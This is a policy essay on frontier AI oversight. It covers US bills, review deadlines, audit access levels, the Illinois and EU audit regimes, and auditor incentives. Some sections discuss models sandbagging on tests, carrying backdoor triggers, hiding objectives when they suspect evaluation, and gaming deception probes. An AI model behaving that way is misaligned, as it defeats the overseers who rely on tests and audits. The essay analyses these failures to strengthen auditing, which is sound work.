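Only MONITOR is a full licensing regime, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They rate SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters if the most dangerous model is one the company hasn't yet sold. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals.

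The powers would begin at different times. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay SAFE's biggest problem. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verification organisations, according to a summary by Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026). MONITOR's approvals could not begin until there was a regulator and organisations able to do the checking. Setting up the regulator may be the slowest part. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticised the July bill for doing little to establish the office meant to run the scheme.

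Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to stop a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, and the department would then have to convince a court.

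Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, having lost two models for 18 days in June on the basis of a letter, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. False accusations lower the compliance threshold, the highest cost at which a party will comply, and judges can filter them out. In the earlier case, with a false-accusation rate of 0.1, the threshold was 9.6. If judges threw out four in five of the false accusations, it would rise to 10.9, and a party facing a cost of 10 would comply again. But if having to go to court also made the government lose or drop a quarter of its sound cases, the threshold would fall to 8.1. The case for a court therefore depends on how often the government could prove an imminent catastrophe in time. Proof will be hardest for risks that nobody has seen before, which are the main reason to have the power. An emergency order that takes effect at once and goes before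 a judge within days would keep most of the protection with less risk.

### Deadlines and staff

Developers want reviews to have deadlines, because a regulator without one can block a model by doing nothing. The June executive order allows 30 days for a voluntary review, after which the government has no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology annotated would make such assessments mandatory. The institute objected that this requirement would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If CAISI couldn't keep pace with every frontier release, the requirement would have little force.

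Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories each release six models a year and a team of reviewers needs 30 days for a proper review. Two teams can review 24 of the 30 models, and the other six are released unreviewed when their deadlines pass. If a review has a 0.7 chance of catching a breach, the average chance over all 30 releases is 0.56. That lowers the compliance threshold in the starting case from 11.2 to just under 9, so a developer facing a cost of 10 cheats again. The real position would be worse, because releases bunch together and a developer with something to hide can pick a busy month.

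CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year. At an assumed $300,000 a person, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for compute. A draft House bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year, along with powers to pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale, according to a question-and-answer sheet from Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026). Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

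The institute's point about missed deadlines holds only if the regulator's power ends when the deadline passes. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, after which they may close the deal unless the agencies have asked for more information or gone to court. In August 2021 the Federal Trade Commission said that it could not keep up with a surge of filings. It began sending companies letters warning that its investigation remained open and that they would close at their own risk, since it could still challenge a merger afterwards. The letters were a weaker check than a finished review. A regulator with SAFE's emergency powers could do the same for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but the deadline is final for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off copies that others have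 downloaded.

Making the developer wait for approval doesn't remove the problem either. In the United States, a drug can't go on sale without approval, even if its reviewers are late. But the Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for decisions since 1992, and they seem to affect the quality of its work. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. Staff at the agency disputed the data. If the finding is right, an understaffed licensing body under MONITOR might let few models through unreviewed but still review many badly.

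### The case for voluntary terms

Supporters of voluntary terms can argue that they take effect faster than legislation. The accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Voluntary terms are also easier to change. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them in a hurry once such models became important. A one-page accord can be given new dates in a single meeting, as this one was.

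The third advantage is cooperation. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch as part of what it called ongoing engagement. If a company expects to be fined for what it discloses, its lawyers will advise it to disclose only what the law requires. This seems a good argument for keeping some channel in which companies can talk freely. It is a weaker argument against having any penalties, since airlines and banks share sensitive information with regulators who can punish them.

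Critics reply that voluntary terms fail when they become expensive. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when the SAFE outline appeared. An earlier set of White House pledges, which 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, offers some evidence for this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. On securing model weights, probably among the most expensive of the promises, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements, so they may have kept that promise better than their scores suggest. But outsiders could not tell, and the pledges gave them no right to check.

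The accord is better in this respect because it at least calls for an outside auditor. But the companies that most need an audit have the most to gain from hiring a lenient firm, or from showing a good firm very little. A signatory can do either without violating the accord.

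## What an audit right must let the auditor see

The White House accord calls for outside auditors but does not entitle them to see any particular model, record or employee. An audit right has to specify in advance what and whom auditors can see, because a company with something to hide will read the wording as narrowly as it can.

### The parts of an audit clause

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer on condition that the developer accepts audits. The contract has to specify what the audit covers, what triggers it, how much notice the developer gets, what the auditor may examine, and who chooses the tests. It also has to specify what stays confidential, what the auditor publishes, and what the developer must do about the findings.

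*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer runs many models at once, including previews for partners, versions with different safeguards for particular customers, and internal research models. An auditor who finds the public model well controlled has learned little about the others. Even the public model may behave differently a week later if staff connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter. A company can also protect its public interface well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

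A date, an event or a suspicion can trigger an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest an in-depth review of governance and security once or twice a year, a separate review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily. If the clause provides only for a yearly audit, a developer that releases a model every two months will have released most of that year's models before the auditor arrives. A month's notice lets the developer make the right staff available, but also gives it time to tidy its records.

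An auditor can check models, records and staff accounts against one another. Testing a model shows what it can do. Release checklists and decision logs show what the company knew when it released the model, and interviews show whether staff follow the written procedure or work around it. The clause should also cover refusals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors can when they qualify an opinion.

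An auditor who cannot choose the tests may end up repeating the company's own. The company should not keep the auditor's questions, since it could train its next model to answer them. Publishing the results requires more compromise, because a full report may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record would include its objections.

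An audit produces only a report unless the developer also has a duty to fix what the auditor finds. The cloud company's contract might give the developer 30 days to correct a serious fault, have the auditor check the repair, and allow the cloud company to suspend service if the fault remains. In the earlier arithmetic, access and testing raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, but only these terms on fixing faults raise q, the chance that detection leads to exclusion.

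### Checking the plan and testing the model

An auditor can ask whether a company did what it promised, or whether its model is safe. Suppose a company publishes a plan to test how much each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any that scores above 50. The auditor finds that staff ran the test, the model scored 45, and the right committee approved the release. The company has complied fully, but the model may still be dangerous because the test was too easy or the limit was too high.

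A compliance audit is cheaper than a safety evaluation and easier to defend, since two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer. To evaluate safety, an auditor must judge whether the test and the limit are adequate, and experts disagree about that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check compliance and evaluate safety, but they acknowledge that the field has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for evaluating safety.

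A law that requires only a compliance audit gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a strict, specific plan can fail in many more ways than one that promises "appropriate" testing. Such an audit is only as useful as the plan, so someone other than the company needs to set minimum requirements for the plan.

### How far inside the model

Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able to send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). It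 can also include permission to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes all the internals, including the weights.

Black-box testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example when the model writes a working cyberattack. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluator may have asked badly, or the model may have refused or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing a version of the model without refusal training rules out refusal as the explanation, and the evaluator can do this without seeing the model's internals.

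Charnock and colleagues also note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. If the trigger is a five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases.

With grey-box access, an evaluator can fine-tune the model to overcome refusals or sandbagging, and so get closer to measuring its full capabilities. With white-box access, the evaluator can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, where a black-box tester has to guess, and can search for the internal mechanism behind a behaviour. Even with full access, the auditor has to infer a large model's aims, because nobody can read them directly from its weights. No level of access to the model replaces documents and interviews, which evaluators call outside-the-box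 access.

Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" are too loose to use on their own in a contract, so the clause should list the items the auditor must be able to see. Charnock and colleagues class word probabilities as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include logits, the closely related raw scores, in the black-box access for their lowest level of audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and settings without the model's internals. A developer that promised only "grey-box access" could hand over server logs, refuse to show any activations, and cite a published definition to justify it.

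### Four levels of assurance

An audit report also needs to state how much confidence readers can place in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible from | Cost |
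|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | January 2026 or earlier | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
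| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, any record or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several audit teams | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or has broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

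Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and check whether staff followed the release procedure. These checks can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, but they would probably miss a secret training run or long, careful concealment.

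The lower levels are thus much better at catching carelessness than fraud. The compliance threshold from the earlier arithmetic, p × q × (V − O), applies to a party considering a deliberate breach, so p is the chance that an audit catches a concealed breach. Suppose that chance is only 10 percent, compared with 70 percent for careless lapses. With q at 0.4 and V − O at 40, the threshold for deliberate cheating is 1.6, rather than the 11.2 that the 70 percent rate would give. An AAL-2 audit may still be well worth a million dollars, since many failures are careless, but it does little to deter a determined cheat.

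The two higher levels are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can disable a safety feature in a moment or carry the weights out on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would need unforgeable records of how the company used its chips, which are among the most sensitive records it has. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, are a partial answer, but they still need too much computation for practical use at scale. The checks also have to run continuously, because a finding can go out of date within days.

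Some of this depends more on willingness than on new methods. American regulators already place inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in AI companies in the same way. These auditors would need intensive vetting and would be hard to supply in large numbers, but there are only a few frontier developers to audit.

### The objection about secrets

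Developers object, with some basis, that every person who can examine a model is another way it can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount that case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the report of a taskforce at RUSI, the British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and the 39 experts consulted for it included staff of frontier developers. The taskforce mapped types of access against seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the company built it, tampering, evasion of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The report's summary lists six types of access, which the final matrix splits into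 eight rows. Most combinations are rated low, medium or high.

The taskforce rates the risk of theft from read-only access to a model's internals as high, meaning that this access is a primary means of attack and theft would be significantly harder without it. An auditor who can read the weights can in principle copy them, and may also learn the design of the network.

The taskforce proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls against theft. The developer would keep the weights in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that prevents them from being taken out. The auditor would send in a program to run alongside the weights, and only the results would leave the enclave. Both sides would limit access to what the evaluation needs, log and review each session, and screen the people involved. The contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the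 auditor to destroy its data afterwards.

These controls would make it very hard to steal the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. If the enclave released ten megabytes of results a day, copying the weights through that channel would take more than 500 years. But a valuable detail of the design might fit on one page, so somebody also has to read the results. The taskforce lists its controls by risk rather than by type of access, and one of them, watermarking a model's outputs, does not fit this case. Watermarking may help a developer recognise a rival model trained on those outputs, but it does not stop somebody copying the weights.

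Enclaves were not ready for the largest models when the taskforce reported. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that ran evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only with small models not in commercial use. Until enclaves work for the largest models, the practical substitute is for vetted auditors to work on monitored machines at the developer's offices. Companies considering a merger do something similar when they let a separate "clean team" study the other side's secrets.

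The objection is therefore a good reason to control how auditors work, but a weaker reason to refuse them access. The taskforce's ratings are expert judgements that it calls indicative, and it acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of its real cases involve criminals, competitors or employees, and no evaluator was at fault in them. In the LLaMA case, Meta had given out the model file, which an audit does not require. The objection is weaker still for black-box access. The taskforce rates the theft risk of such access as medium because of distillation, which paying customers can also attempt.

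### The Illinois audit

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that meet two thresholds. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a developer that reaches the frontier with less compute or revenue needs no audit.

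Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the delay as time to build auditing expertise. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

Each year the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks and securing the weights, but the act sets no maximum level of risk for a model. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, because that duty is in section 15.

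The act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. It does not mention access to models, interviews with staff or tests run by the auditor. An auditor could argue for some of these because the report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, and that seems hard to judge from documents alone. But a company could reply that "materials" means documents, and the act gives the auditor no procedure for settling the dispute. The company may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises.

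Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask to see the report, but the act allows redactions in that version too. The officials who enforce the law may therefore never see the most important passage unless they obtain it in a lawsuit.

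A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, which is the most a company can be fined the first time it has no audit at all. A company that skipped the audit would also have no report to publish, which might count as a second violation, and customers or investors could punish it more severely than the state. Still, for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

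The act does not oblige a company to carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, that breach violates the act, and the report gives the attorney general evidence of it. But the company can avoid repeating the violation by changing either its conduct or its framework. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If the auditor thinks the framework was too weak from the start, the company does not have to strengthen it.

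### Europe's power to look inside

The EU's AI Act gives the right of access to a public authority, the European Commission. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the developer of a general-purpose model must keep under the Act, along with any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

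The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it restated this power in a regulation on how it will conduct evaluations. That regulation came into force on 10 August 2026 and also covers the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

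Access to source code is of limited use to an auditor, because training stores a language model's abilities and tendencies in its weights, and the code that runs the model reveals little about what it will do. Article 92 does not name weights or activations, so white-box access depends on how broadly the Commission can read "appropriate technical means". A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which makes refusal far more expensive than in Illinois. Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, whereas Illinois imposes no duty to fix problems.

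However, the Commission is not obliged to evaluate any particular model, and it may seldom use its power to examine one in depth. Illinois guarantees an audit every year, though that audit may be shallow. A developer deciding whether to cheat in the EU would weigh a small chance of a thorough examination, which depends largely on how many qualified people the AI Office can spare.

The Code of Practice partly fills the gap by bringing in private evaluators. Its signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But as Hurel and colleagues point out, the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, so the text can't settle a dispute between a developer and an evaluator over whether black-box access is enough. The taskforce wants developers,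 evaluators and policymakers to agree on one set of access levels and match them to kinds of evaluation, and it offers the levels set out by Charnock and colleagues as one candidate. The Commission could do much of this through guidance, for example by stating that a test for sandbagging requires permission to fine-tune.

### Claims that testing cannot support

Some of the most important safety claims are about absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective or will not deceive the people overseeing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing outputs cannot establish such claims. A model that conceals an objective whenever it suspects a test produces the same test results as a model that never had the objective. More tests of the same kind do not help if the model recognises them too. They accept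 that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently.

The paper compares the access that the evidence for each of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks seems to require with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. In the seven cases it discusses most closely, that routine access was never sufficient for every claim. The comparison depends on an interpretation of the texts, and only four of the 21 were checked against the primary source. It may also overstate what the law demands. Illinois's act, passed after the paper was written, requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but not to prove that the model won't.

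A company can therefore comply with the law and pass its audit even though no one has verified that its model has no hidden objective. This becomes a problem if customers or legislators take the clean audit as proof of safety. Accountants have long called a similar problem the expectation gap, meaning the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of company accounts expect of them.

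Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look for evidence inside the model as well. Auditors could use a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict, for example, whether it is being deceptive. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Auditors could also use activation patching, which means altering or disabling parts of the network to see whether a behaviour changes. They could then compare the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced the mechanism they found.

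In the proposed pilot, a developer would make a claim that an auditor can check, such as that its model refuses detailed requests for help making biological weapons. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The auditor would try to reproduce the developer's evidence in a secure enclave, using a fixed amount of computing time, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

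This would be a real improvement on taking the developer's word, but much of the original problem would remain. An auditor can observe whether a model refuses a request, but the absence of a hidden objective is much harder to put in the form the pilot requires. Developers might also train a model to satisfy the probe, a risk that Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. The enclaves they describe can run probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set of tests on the largest models.

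Even an accurate probe produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. An auditor should treat each alarm as a reason to look closer, because the incentive to comply would weaken if providers acted on false accusations.

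Seth and Sankarapu also propose that auditors limit each conclusion to what the evidence supports, which requires no new tools or laws. After three weeks of black-box testing, for example, an auditor can report that the model showed no sign of deception in those tests, and disclose that the auditor had no access to the model's activations. The auditor should not certify that the model is honest.

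## Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

An auditor with full access can still write a report that flatters the company. If the company chose the auditor and pays the fee, the auditor has a reason to do so.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

A company that dislikes its audit can hire another auditor next year. Auditors know this, and a firm with a reputation for leniency finds it easier to win work. A firm that skips careful testing can also undercut one that does it, because a company that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for the testing.

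Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million from a developer over the coming years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. An honest critical report would then cost the auditor $500,000 on average. Suppose also that if the auditor were exposed as lenient, it would lose this client and another of equal value, for a total of $2 million. The auditor would be better off financially being honest only if the chance of exposure were above 25 percent.

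Philanthropists partly fund many AI evaluations, which makes the developer's fee less important. But evaluators also need access to the next model, and developers mostly grant it voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose that access. A legal right of access would at least reduce this pressure, which remains even if evaluators refuse the developer's money.

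### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator.

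The system had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and which the regulator could withdraw for false reporting. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

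The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

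The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old system to check how honest its auditors were. The auditors had reported 7 percent of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

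The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but did so more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. In terms of the compliance threshold, better audits raised p everywhere, but plants cleaned up only where q was already high.

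The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Because they tested the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

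### From factories to AI laboratories

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, but parts of the remedy tested in Gujarat depend on features of that market. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the experiment, and any of them could measure smoke from a boiler. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, were small: METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo roughly 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so assigning evaluators at random could easily send the wrong experts.

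A pollution auditor needs about a day per visit, while a moderately deep audit of an AI developer takes months, much of it spent learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this initial learning takes a lot of effort. A long assignment gives the auditor time to become friendly with the client, but if the client can't shorten or renew it, the auditor has little to gain from pleasing them.

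Repeat checks work where two competent people should get the same number. For example, a second team could rerun a dangerous-capability test on a saved copy of the same model and compare the scores. Repeat checks don't work for judgements such as whether a safety committee has real authority, because experts may disagree in good faith. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its opinion.

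Inspectors would also have to recheck a larger share of AI audits. If they revisited one plant in five, an audit team in Gujarat that falsified reports for 15 plants would have a 96 percent chance of facing at least one recheck. At the same rate, an AI auditor that is lenient with one client would have a 20 percent chance. That is below the 25 percent needed in the example above, even if the recheck never misses anything. Because there are only a few frontier developers, inspectors could recheck part of every audit.

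### How China opened its audit files

In financial auditing, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a public body inspects the auditors' work. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors re-examine a sample of finished audits, and the board can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

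The rules also apply to foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong refused to let the board inspect firms there, while Chinese companies stayed on American exchanges. According to the PCAOB (2021), the authorities insisted that the board could see audit papers only under a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented any agreement from being completed or fully carried out.

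The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2020, introduced a penalty for the refusal. According to the National Law Review, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must identify each year the listed companies whose auditors the board cannot inspect. After three such years in a row, it must ban trading in their shares.

The board made its first formal finding of obstruction in December 2021. The affected audit firms had signed the accounts of 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. KPMG notes that the Senate had voted in June 2021 to cut the countdown from three years to two. The change was not yet law, but investors had to consider that a ban might come in 2023 instead of 2024.

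Orrick (2022), a law firm, dates the softening of China's position to April 2022. That month the Chinese securities regulator began helping the board obtain documents for its investigations. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement. It covered three demands that the board had set out in advance:

- The board alone would choose which firms and audits to examine.
- Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed.
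- They could interview, and take testimony from, anyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says the inspectors chose the kinds of audit China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. On 15 December the board found that it had complete access and withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the countdown.

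Congress shortened the countdown two weeks later, on 29 December. The SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that a company now faces a ban after two consecutive years on the list. The new law came too late to produce the August agreement, though the prospect of it may have helped. Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, welcomed the change as a way to keep up the pressure, according to the PCAOB (2022). The SEC had listed 174 companies before the board withdrew its finding.

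### Why the threat was believable

Williams credited the access entirely to the leverage that the Act created. The threat very likely played some part, since China had refused for more than a decade and then agreed within two years of the Act. But a regulator has reasons to praise a law that strengthened it, and China may have had other motives, such as reassuring investors in a bad year for its technology shares.

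The Act's most important feature was probably that it left officials little discretion over the punishment. Once the board had reported obstruction for the required number of years, the SEC had to ban trading, even if the White House or Wall Street would have preferred to wait. The board still had to decide whether China was obstructing it, but the three demands made that a fairly factual question. Putting off the ban would have required a false finding or a new law. In most of the AI arrangements described so far, someone must decide to punish a valuable customer or a national champion, and can always put it off.

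The threat was also large, although the companies stood to lose less than their total value of $1.9 trillion, because many could have moved their listing to Hong Kong. Some did leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits out of the board's reach. For the others, leaving was evidently worse than opening the files.

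The penalty fell on companies, but only the Chinese government could end the obstruction. The threat worked because that government wanted its companies to be able to raise money in New York. An AI developer whose government forbids foreign inspectors would be in the same position, and threatening to cut off its chips would achieve little if that government cared more about protecting its secrets than about the developer's access to chips.

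After winning access, the board found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected, according to its May 2023 reports. The dispute continued. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). If the board finds obstruction again, the two-year countdown restarts.

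### What the remedies would cost

Central assignment deals with the conflict most directly, because it stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. But the developer also loses control over who sees its secrets. It could be allowed to reject a candidate over a stated conflict of interest or security concern, with someone else judging whether the reason is genuine. Whoever assigns auditors would also need to match their skills to the job, so assignments would be less random than in Gujarat and more open to favouritism.

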